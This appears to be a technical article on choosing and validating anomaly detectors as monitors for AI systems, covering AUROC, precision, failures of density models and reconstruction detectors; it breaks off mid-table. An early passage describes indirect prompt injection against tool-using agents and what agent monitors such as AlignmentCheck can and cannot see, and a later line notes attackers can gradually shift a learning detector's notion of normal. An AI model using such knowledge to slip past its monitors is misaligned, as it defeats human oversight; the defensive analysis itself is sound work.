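# Choosing and validating anomaly detectors for monitoring AI systems

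## What an anomaly detector is and how its quality is measured

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning for finding observations that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it to spot suspicious card payments, manufacturers to find faulty parts, and network administrators to notice intruders. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". An anomaly detector learns that concept from examples that are mostly or entirely ordinary, then gives each new case an anomaly score, a number that rises the more the case differs from the ordinary examples.

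Developers now use anomaly detectors as one kind of monitor for AI systems. A monitor is any system that watches an AI system's inputs, internal states or actions and can raise an alarm. Choosing a good detector is difficult because training measures how well it fits ordinary cases, while its owner wants to know how well it will catch a few particular bad ones.

### What a monitor can read

An input monitor reads what goes into a model, such as a user's request or an uploaded document, and can stop a request before the model answers it. Other monitors read activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. They often use a probe, a small classifier whose only input is those numbers. Action monitors matter most for agents, language models that carry out a user's task by calling tools such as mail clients, payment services and web browsers.

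In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of its user. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, suggest looking for hijackings in the log of an agent's tool calls, because an attacker who controls the agent can do harm only by making it use those tools. Detectors differ in how much of that record they read. Some of those tested in the paper read at most tool names, argument counts and the length of each tool's output. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, gives a language model the original request and a list of what the agent has done, and has it judge whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. It reads tool names and arguments but no tool output, so the planted text never reaches it directly. A monitor that reads the output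 has more evidence, but also takes in more text that the attacker wrote.

### From data to alarm

One common type of detector is the autoencoder. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of research on faulty sounds in electric car cabins. One half of the network compresses a recording into a shorter list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the recording from that list. Training on healthy recordings minimizes the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt versions, which is the training objective, or loss. For a new recording, the same squared difference serves as the anomaly score, on the assumption that the network will poorly rebuild sounds unlike those it trained on.

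A detector's score is not always the same as its training loss. A density model estimates how probable each kind of case is, and usually uses the negative logarithm of that probability as its score. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example has no training loss.

Someone has to set the score above which the monitor flags a case. Ruff and colleagues describe the usual way to set this threshold without any examples of anomalies, which is to choose a tolerable share of ordinary cases to flag and then find the threshold from the distribution of ordinary scores. With 10,000 held-out ordinary cases and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold is just below the hundredth-highest score.

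In Abbasi and colleagues' setup, the detector scores each agent session once, after it has finished, and an alert sends the session to an analyst for review. Even when detection succeeds, the analyst learns of the hijack only after the session has ended. A monitor that pauses the agent mid-task could prevent the damage, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

### Unusual, harmful and targeted events

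Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a case whose probability density under ordinary behaviour falls below some cut-off, so an anomaly need not be harmful. Their example is a warning that somebody is trying to log in to your account, sent because you are using a hotel's computer on a business trip. They also distinguish an anomaly in the narrow sense (a dog among cats) from an outlier (a rare breed of cat) and a novelty (a new breed of cat), but then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. The distinction still matters to an agent's owner. An agent that starts using a newly installed calendar tool is a novelty, but a detector may well give it the same score as an agent under an attacker's control.

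Harmful events can also look ordinary. A fraudulent payment may have the same amount and time of day as a legitimate one. Similarly, an image of a dog may match an image of a particular cat more closely, pixel for pixel, than images of two cat breeds match each other. If the detector keeps learning after deployment, an attacker may be able to gradually change what it classifies as normal.

The target deviation is the kind of event the monitor is meant to catch, and the monitor's owner has to define it. Suppose the target is a hijacked agent. An agent that deletes the user's files by mistake has done harm, but it wasn't hijacked. An agent that encounters a planted instruction and ignores it also falls outside the target, even though its session was unusual and contained a real attack. Such failed attacks can be numerous. Abbasi and colleagues took 2,294 compromised agent runs and 4,987 runs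 with failed attacks from one benchmark, and they scored the failed attacks separately. Whether an alarm on a failed attack counts as true or false depends on the definition, so two published detection rates for "attacks" may not describe the same task.

### One-class training and supervised classification

One-class training uses only ordinary examples. This is practical because ordinary data is plentiful, while examples of the target deviation may be rare, expensive or not yet in existence. However, the ordinary data must cover the full range of legitimate behaviour and contain few undetected deviations. Ruff and colleagues call the presence of such deviations contamination. The more of them the training set contains, the more the learned boundary shifts to include them. Ordinary behaviour also changes over time, so a detector trained on last year's users may flag legitimate behaviour by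 current users.

A supervised classifier trains on labelled examples of both ordinary cases and target deviations. Its loss therefore rewards separating the two, and held-out examples of both kinds can test it. But anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, Ruff and colleagues observe, so labelled anomalies rarely represent the whole class, and a classifier can do well on the attacks in its training set and miss new ones. Computer security has the same trade-off. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts systems that look for signatures of known intrusions, and have difficulty with unknown ones, with anomaly-based systems, which are meant to catch novel attacks.

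Many detectors fall in between. A few labelled anomalies added to a mass of unlabelled data can improve detection significantly, according to Ruff and colleagues. A method called Outlier Exposure goes further and uses large collections of unrelated material, such as stock photographs or the English Wikipedia, as stand-ins for anomalies. The stand-ins may not resemble what turns up in use. (The vocabulary is unsettled here. Some authors call one-class training "unsupervised" and others "semi-supervised", so it is safer to check what data a method used than to go by its label.)

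### Four measures of detection

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of target deviations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen target deviation scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case, with ties counting as half. For example, if three ordinary cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two deviations score 3 and 5, the deviation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that ranks cases at random gets 0.5. Only the order of the scores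 matters, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms doesn't change the AUROC.

The analyst who receives the alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that are true. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are target deviations:

precision = (prevalence × true-positive rate) ÷ [prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

Precision is the share of alarms triggered by deviations rather than ordinary cases. If one case in a thousand is a target deviation, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will have low precision. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 deviations and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary cases. The analyst gets 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are true, so the precision is about 8%.

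Raising the true-positive rate to 100% here would lift precision only to about 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to about 47%. Axelsson considered a harder case, in which a small computer network logs a million records a day and about 20 of them belong to intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to so many false alarms, but studies of control rooms in power stations and mills suggested to him that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

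The formula assumes that the two rates stay the same when prevalence changes, and that all of its figures refer to the same unit. With agents, it is easy to confuse steps with sessions. AlignmentCheck flags a whole session if it flags any step in it. If the false-positive rate were 1% per step and errors were independent across steps, a benign session of 20 steps would have about an 18% chance of being flagged.

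AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, so a detector can have a good AUROC and poor precision. One hijack detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate. For this reason, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that ROC plots can mislead when ordinary cases far outnumber anomalous ones. The forum post *PSA* asks researchers who publish classifiers for misaligned AI behaviour to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%.

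### Why validation loss has no term for deviations

All four measures except the false-positive rate require target deviations, or at least their prevalence. A developer who has only ordinary data usually falls back on validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data. Written side by side, for a detector *f*, the two quantities are:

validation loss of *f* = average of loss(*f*, *x*) over ordinary cases *x*

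AUROC of *f* = probability that score(*f*, *d*) > score(*f*, *x*), for a random target deviation *d* and a random ordinary case *x* (plus half the probability of a tie)

The definition of AUROC includes the deviation *d*, but the validation loss doesn't depend on it, so the same set of validation losses is compatible with opposite rankings of the detectors. Suppose one detector models how many tool calls an agent makes and another models whom the agent emails. The first does better if an attacker floods the agent with tasks, and the second does better if the attacker has the agent send one message to a stranger. Each detector's validation loss is the same in both cases because the ordinary sessions are the same, so choosing the detector with the lower loss will be wrong in one of them.

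In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) define a detector's total risk as (1 − α) times its error rate on ordinary cases plus α times its error rate on deviations, where α is the prevalence of deviations. The learning algorithm can draw samples only from the ordinary distribution. Kunte and colleagues, writing as engineers, note that a low error on healthy recordings is desirable but doesn't indicate the error on faulty ones, and that detection depends on the difference between the two. That difference can vanish, as De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*. They prove that for one family of detectors, a loss of zero gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, across the region the training inputs cover.

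When a detector's loss is also its score, a lower loss on ordinary data implies better detection only if we assume that the improvement does not carry over to the deviations the detector is meant to catch. If a better autoencoder reconstructs ordinary recordings more accurately but faulty ones as badly as before, the gap between their average scores widens, and AUROC will usually rise. If it also reconstructs faulty recordings more accurately, the gap may shrink. We cannot tell which is happening from ordinary data alone.

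A more general answer is to assume a distribution for the deviations. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the reference distribution against which a method measures how concentrated the ordinary data is. They show that finding the regions where ordinary data is sparse, relative to that reference, amounts to telling ordinary cases from draws of the reference distribution. The risk to minimise is then

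risk of *f* = 1/(1 + ρ) × (share of ordinary cases flagged) + ρ/(1 + ρ) × (share of reference cases let through)

where ρ is the density at or below which a case counts as anomalous. The term for deviations is back, and a developer can estimate it by sampling from the reference distribution, so a test set can now compare one algorithm with another. The comparison is only as good as the reference. Many popular methods tacitly take it to be uniform, with every possible case equally likely to be the anomaly. For a monitor of language models that would be a strange choice, since nearly all strings of characters are gibberish, and a detector could reach a low risk by telling English from noise while missing every fluent malicious request.

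Calling an input "low density" assumes a particular scale of measurement, because density depends on the scale. For example, measuring messages by the logarithm of their length rather than their length changes their densities. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) analyze such changes in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* and conclude that likelihood-based anomaly detection rests on strong assumptions that its users seldom state.

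Other theorists have asked which weaker assumptions would be enough. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that detection is impossible to learn in several scenarios, but notes that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection may not be learnable even when ordinary cases and deviations never overlap. If a known minimum distance separates the two, a suitable algorithm exists, but there is no preset limit on how many ordinary examples it needs unless the ordinary cases also lie within a bounded region. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. Their positive results concern specially built procedures, so even a guarantee that attacks lie far from ordinary sessions would not make the autoencoder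 with the lower validation loss the better detector.

### Four separate choices

Choosing a detector involves at least four decisions. The first is which algorithm to use, such as an autoencoder, a density model or a nearest-neighbour distance. Validation loss is not a valid way to compare them, because a squared error and a log-probability have different units.

Within one algorithm, the developer picks settings, such as how far an autoencoder compresses its input. The losses from different settings are comparable, but the setting with the lowest loss may not give the best detector, because a network with room to copy its input may copy faults as well. An exhaustive search over settings does not help if it optimises the wrong measure. Kunte and colleagues single out the settings that govern a model's sensitivity to outliers as especially hard to tune on healthy data.

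Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points. Developers usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss. De Melo Costa and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best detection can come much earlier, and that its position changes with the random seed, so a stopping point that worked in one run may not work in the next.

Choosing a threshold is a separate problem from ranking cases, because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Ordinary data is most useful here, since the false-positive rate depends only on ordinary cases. If a team runs 100,000 sessions a day and can review 50 false alarms, the rate must stay at or below about 0.05%. Estimating so small a rate takes a lot of data, because 1,000 held-out sessions would produce only half a false alarm on average. The team won't know what share of attacks the monitor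 catches at that threshold until someone tests it on attacks. Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold where it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, which they could do only because they had labelled attacks. Any threshold also applies to only one checkpoint of one detector. Retraining may change the scale of the scores, and the old threshold will then produce a different false-positive rate.

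## Image density models that rate foreign images as more normal

Experiments with image models in 2018 cast doubt on whether validation loss is a reliable guide to how well density models detect anomalies. It should work better for these models than for other detectors, because their training loss and anomaly score are the same quantity. But models that described one collection of photographs well gave even higher likelihoods to pictures from a very different collection. Researchers still disagree about the cause and about whether a better density model would fix the problem.

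### Low likelihood as an anomaly score

A density model gives each possible input *x* a density *p*(*x*), which is probability per unit of volume. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the densities of the training examples as high as possible, which is the same as minimising

loss = average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training examples

For images, researchers usually divide this loss by the number of pixel values and report it in bits per dimension. A language model's next-token loss is the same kind of quantity for text. Glow, a widely used density model, converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps. Training pushes those numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Because every step is reversible, the developer can compute the exact density of the original image.

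The anomaly score for a new image is −log *p*(*x*). Because total probability must equal 1, a model can raise the density of familiar images only by lowering it elsewhere, and it seemed obvious that unfamiliar images would get the lower density. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) traces the idea of scoring anomalies this way to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term in image research for data from a different source than the training data.) For a long time, no image model was accurate enough to try the idea on, until Glow and its contemporaries.

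In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to images from CIFAR-10.

Montazeran and Köthe reproduced the result with Glow, and got it again after training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reprints a comparison in which a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, had an AUROC of 0.091 with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and SVHN as the foreign images. The score was a bound on the likelihood rather than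 the likelihood itself, and it rated the house number as more normal than the photograph in about 91% of pairs of images. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC for these datasets but lower it for others. With faces as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, the same method's AUROC would fall from 0.814 to 0.186.

The effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. This seems to be partly because these models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels are related, so a smooth image with few edges is easy to predict, whether it shows a frog or the number 7. That explanation doesn't settle whether the models estimate the true density poorly or whether density is the wrong thing to estimate.

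### The same data in another encoding

Le Lan and Dinh asked whether a perfect density model would solve the problem. The same scene can be encoded in many ways, and two encodings contain the same information if each can be converted into the other without loss. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an ideal detector should therefore flag the same cases in both encodings, but a detector that uses density may not, even if its density model is perfect.

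Suppose the ordinary cases are numbers between 0 and 1, with density 2*x*. The point 0.9 has density 1.8 and the point 0.2 has density 0.4, so 0.2 looks more anomalous. Now record each case as *y* = *x*⁴ instead. This loses no information, because the fourth root recovers *x*. The new density is the old density divided by the rate at which *y* changes with *x*:

density of *y* = 2*x* ÷ 4*x*³ = 1 ÷ 2*x*²

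The case that used to be 0.9 now has a density of about 0.62, while the one that used to be 0.2 has a density of 12.5, so the order has reversed. The fourth power squeezes small numbers together. Cases between 0.1 and 0.3 make up 8% of the total in either encoding, but they now occupy an interval of length 0.008 instead of 0.2. If we had squared *x* instead, every case would have density 1, and the detector couldn't rank them.

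Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is a general problem. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible re-encoding that makes the density of every case equal its score, and it only has to change one coordinate. Requiring a familiar overall distribution doesn't help either, because with two or more coordinates, a re-encoding can swap the densities of one ordinary case and one anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Glow's conversion of images to a standard Gaussian therefore offers no special protection.

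They also build an example from coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. However, the white pixels are so similar to one another that their density equals that of the black ones, so a perfect density model flags only the dark grey.

Le Lan and Dinh accept the objection that nobody designs image formats to fool anomaly detectors, but point out that camera settings and downsampling also change the encoding, for reasons unrelated to anomalies. So does the choice between two standard ways of recording colour. Their proofs show only that density can't guarantee anomaly detection. They don't show that density will fail in any particular encoding, or that encoding caused the failure with CIFAR-10.

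Dividing the density of ordinary cases by the density of some background distribution avoids the problem, because re-encoding changes both by the same factor, which cancels. In the example above, with a background that is uniform in *x*, the ratio at 0.9 is 1.8 before re-encoding and 0.62 ÷ 0.34, or 1.8, afterwards. But the developer has to choose the background. As with the reference distribution of Steinwart and colleagues, this amounts to guessing what anomalies look like, and a poor guess can make the ratio useless. One published ratio method, which uses a model of deliberately corrupted images as its background, had an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the comparison that Barkley and colleagues reprint.

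### The densest case may be untypical

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be unlike anything in the data. For example, if each ordinary case is a list of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, the density is highest where all the numbers are zero. But a sample's distance from that point is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is typically about √1000, or 31.6, and almost always between 29 and 34. The density at the all-zero point is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample, but the region around it has so little volume that samples practically never fall there. A detector that flags low likelihood would rate the all-zero case as the most normal case possible.

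This led Nalisnick and colleagues to propose a typicality test in 2019. It compares a case's log density with the average for ordinary data and flags large differences in either direction. The test flags the all-zero case because its density is far too high, and it can flag house numbers for the same reason. In the comparison that Barkley and colleagues reprint, the test had an AUROC of 0.870 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.548 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The test can't separate foreign images from ordinary ones when their likelihoods are about the same.

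Typicality also depends on what we measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that we could judge a Gaussian sample by the average of its numbers rather than by its distance from zero. By that measure, the all-zero sample is typical. A list of 1,000 ones is at exactly the typical distance from zero, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations from the expected value. Using log density makes the result depend on the encoding again, even though it looks like a principled way to choose between such measures. If an encoding makes the density uniform, every sample passes the test.

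### Is the model at fault?

Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath give a rival explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). They agree that no test is guaranteed to beat chance against an unspecified kind of anomaly. But according to Le Lan and Dinh, they assume that the ordinary and foreign images do not overlap, and conclude that errors in the models caused the 2018 failures. If no photograph of an animal or vehicle could also be a picture of a house number, the true density of CIFAR-10-like photographs is zero at every house number, so a perfect model would separate the two collections completely.

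Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding slight random noise to the photographs would make their density positive everywhere, so we shouldn't be confident that the two collections never overlap. This is correct but explains little about the house numbers. With the noise, the true density at a house number would be positive but tiny, and a perfect model working on pixels would still rank nearly all house numbers below nearly all photographs. Reversing that order would take an extreme re-encoding that nobody uses. Model errors therefore look like the better explanation for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

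Errors of this kind barely change validation loss, so a developer who relies on it could easily miss them. Suppose a model is perfect except that it puts 1% of its probability on house numbers. Its average loss on photographs rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Spread over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.000005 bits per dimension. Yet the model would give house numbers a higher average density than photographs if house numbers occupied less than about a hundredth of the volume that photographs do. In 3,072 dimensions, a region that is 0.15% narrower in each dimension has about a hundredth of the volume.

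More data may not fix the error either, because detection isn't always learnable even when normal and anomalous data don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is learnable if there is also a known limit on how abruptly the density of either group can change, but it is unclear whether natural images meet this condition.

When the two groups do overlap, a perfect density model may not be the best detector, even in a simple case. Li and colleagues take ordinary cases from a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign cases from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the mean of the ordinary cases far below 0 fits them badly, but it flags the largest values, and its AUROC approaches 0.921. Model error can't explain the true density's lower AUROC, because the true density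 has no error. The bad model's advantage depends on where the foreign cases are, though. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855.

Both explanations can be right, for different pairs of datasets. Estimation error matters most when the foreign images do not overlap with the ordinary ones. When they do overlap, the shape and position of the foreign group also matter.

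### Models that fit better and detect worse

Li and colleagues then tested whether better density models are better detectors. In one experiment, they trained density models of different sizes on CelebA faces and used each to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that assigned the lowest likelihoods to held-out faces had poor AUROC. As those likelihoods rose, AUROC improved at first and then fell. A defender of the estimation explanation could reply that even the best of these models estimated density poorly for kinds of images absent from its training data.

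Their other experiment is harder to explain that way. It used features, which are activations from a late layer of a neural network, here an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to each class, using the covariance (how the features vary together) measured in the training data. They then gradually replaced this covariance with one that treats every feature as independent and equally variable. Each step lowered the likelihood of held-out ordinary images but improved the detection of images from unfamiliar classes.

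Some overlap between ordinary and foreign images probably contributed. The researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both kinds, and it couldn't fully separate them, although a more flexible classifier might have done better. They also found that detection depends on which directions in the features the detector uses. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of a closely related detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for unfamiliar ImageNet-like classes made detection of textures and wildlife photographs worse, so a developer would need to know which kind of deviation to look for before choosing directions.

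Montazeran and Köthe varied training time instead of model size, comparing a Glow model trained for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) with its earlier checkpoints. They used likelihood as the score, CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and German traffic signs as the foreign images. AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 after 250. They attribute the drop to growing overlap between the likelihoods of the two groups, but this nearly restates the result, since AUROC usually falls when scores overlap more.

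Most of their results use a different score, which measures how much a single training step on the new image would change each layer of the model. An image is suspicious if these changes differ from those that ordinary images cause. The results below are for single images, with 1,000 test images from each dataset. ImageNet32 contains ImageNet photographs reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Early checkpoint (epoch) | AUROC, early | AUROC, fully trained |
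|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 100 | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Early checkpoints matched or beat the final model on most pairs, often by tiny margins, but the final model did much better in the last two rows. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten early checkpoints, and the one they report ranges from the first epoch to the 150th depending on the training data and on whether the detector scores one image or five together. If they picked it by looking at the test results, the comparison is biased towards early stopping. A developer with no foreign images would have no obvious way to find the right epoch. The table is good evidence that the model with the lowest loss need not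 be the best detector, but it doesn't justify always stopping early.

### Density measured on learned features

Other recent work has had more success by estimating the density of features instead of pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of a small image classifier's features. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the likelihood of the features detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.091 for the pixel-based diffusion model in Barkley and colleagues' table. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

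Järve and colleagues also prove that ranking cases by the density of ordinary data gives the best possible AUROC if the foreign cases are spread evenly over the space. Whether they are spread evenly depends on the encoding, which fits with Le Lan and Dinh's argument. This is a reason to look for an encoding in which foreign cases are spread roughly evenly. Features may come closer than pixels because training a classifier discards much of the fine detail that dominates a pixel model.

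They report that better density estimators detected foreign images better on these features, and that longer training also helped. The likelihoods of ordinary test images and foreign images were inseparable after 59 epochs but clearly separated after about 2,000, the reverse of what happened with Glow on traffic signs. On the harder CIFAR-10 tests, where the foreign images resemble the ordinary ones, the diffusion model's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.692 for a single Gaussian.

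The pattern has exceptions. On the harder tests with ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the diffusion model's AUROC fell to 0.522, while the single Gaussian's was 0.709. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for so many classes, in which case a better fit might still have helped. But a mixture of several Gaussians, which is more flexible than a single Gaussian, also did worse than the single one on the harder tests for all three training sets. The researchers report AUROCs but not the matching held-out likelihoods, so we can't tell whether the estimators that detected better also fitted better. When they scored the ImageNet-200 images by the diffusion model's errors at removing noise, given each of the classifier's five most likely classes, AUROC rose to 0.809, so the features contained useful information about foreign images that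 the likelihood had missed.

Barkley and colleagues kept the density model simple and improved the features. They fitted a single Gaussian, without class labels, to the features of DINOv3, a family of large pretrained image models. They scored each image by its distance from the average ordinary image, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. This score ranks images exactly as the Gaussian's density would. In the table, SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of images from unfamiliar classes, chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet.

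| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Larger models did much better on the difficult pairs, but AUROC fell slightly on SVHN, which was already easy. The choice of detector also mattered less with larger models. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the Gaussian and a more elaborate detector shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. The results on text were more mixed. With features from the Qwen3 language models, AUROC for spotting unfamiliar kinds of user request rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But when film reviews were the ordinary text, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951, lower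 than the 0.965 of BERT, a much older and smaller model.

These improvements don't contradict the experiments in which a better fit hurt detection, because Li and colleagues kept the features the same and changed how well the density model fitted them, whereas Barkley and colleagues changed the features and kept the same kind of density model. The larger DINOv3 models improved detection because the scores of foreign images moved away from those of ordinary images faster than the ordinary scores spread out.

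A developer can't use validation likelihood to choose which features to use. Doubling the value of all 1,000 features lowers a fitted Gaussian's average log density by 1,000 × log 2, or about 693, without changing how it ranks the cases. Different pretrained models also produce different numbers of features on different scales, so their likelihoods aren't comparable. The developer needs foreign examples to compare the features.

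Those examples should be new to both the pretrained model and the density model. Li and colleagues found that some classifiers were much better at detecting unfamiliar classes if their pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" images came, though their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A test built from popular public datasets could overstate how well a detector works in the same way, because a large pretrained model may have seen similar images, while an attacker's inputs may be new to it.

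## Reconstruction detectors that get worse as their loss falls

An autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error, the distance between a case and its rebuilt version. Over a long training run, detection can improve and then get worse while the loss keeps falling. Some reconstruction detectors provably can't detect anything when they fit perfectly, whereas researchers still argue about why image density models fail.

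### Rebuilding cases unlike the training data

An autoencoder is useful as a detector only if it reconstructs anomalies worse than ordinary cases. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct even anomalies that are far from the ordinary data.

Linear autoencoders are the simplest case. Suppose a machine has two sensors. The first normally reads between 0 and 1, and the second always reads twice the first. A linear autoencoder that compresses each pair of readings into one number will learn the line the pairs lie on and rebuild every point on that line exactly. Readings of 100 and 200 therefore get a score of 0, although they are far outside the normal range. Readings of 0.5 and 1.2 get a higher score, about 0.09, because they are slightly off the line.

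*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that the same thing can happen between groups of ordinary cases. If the first sensor reads 0 to 1 when the machine idles and 9 to 10 when it runs, readings of 5 and 10 also get a score of 0, even if they mean the machine has jammed.

Ideally, an autoencoder's reconstruction error would rise as the density of the training data fell, but the usual loss doesn't require this. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) therefore argues that an autoencoder should learn the distribution of ordinary data rather than simply minimise its error.

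### Fixed targets and the proof of collapse

De Melo Costa and colleagues place the autoencoder in a wider class, which they call fixed-target detectors. Each one trains a network *m* to output a target *T*(*x*), which the designer specifies in advance as a function of the input *x* alone:

loss = average of ‖*m*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖² over the training inputs

score of *x* = ‖*m*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference. An autoencoder's target is *x* itself. Deep SVDD, another common detector, uses the same target for every input. In contraction matching, the target is −*x*, the step from the input back to the origin. For a one-step rectified-flow detector, the target is the velocity along a straight path to a fixed endpoint.

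A network could learn to copy its input, negate it or always give the same output without learning what normal data looks like. Each of these rules works on every input, so a network that learns one in general form will have no error on anomalies either. De Melo Costa and colleagues call the resulting loss of detection "convergence collapse".

The proof assumes that the network can compute the target exactly and that both are continuous, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The loss is an average of squared distances, which can't be negative, so if the loss is zero, the output must equal the target for all training inputs except perhaps a set with probability zero. Every point in the region that the training inputs cover has matching inputs arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity the output equals the target at that point too. The whole region therefore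 scores 0. Every anomaly there ties with every ordinary case, and since ties count as half, the AUROC is 1/2.

Whether this matters depends on whether anomalies fall inside the region. They do for contraction matching and rectified flow, because training mixes Gaussian noise into the inputs, which spreads them over the whole space, so the proof covers these detectors completely. Autoencoders and Deep SVDD train on clean ordinary data, so the proof implies a score of 0 only where ordinary data lies. Their scores elsewhere depend on how the network extrapolates, and De Melo Costa and colleagues have observed the collapse in these detectors but not proved it. An autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also violates the proof's assumption that the network can compute the target, because it can't copy every input.

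The proof covers only the case where the loss is exactly zero. Before that point, all the scores could shrink almost to zero while the anomalies still scored highest.

### A worked example

A small example shows how detection can fail before the loss reaches zero. The ordinary cases lie at the four points (±1, ±0.1), and there is one anomaly at (0, 3). The network tries to copy its input, but it multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by *b*. The 0.8 stays fixed while training raises *b*:

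loss = 0.2² + 0.1² × (1 − *b*)² = 0.04 + 0.01 × (1 − *b*)²

score of each ordinary case = √loss

score of the anomaly = 3 × (1 − *b*)

| *b* | Loss | Ordinary score | Anomaly's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 1 |
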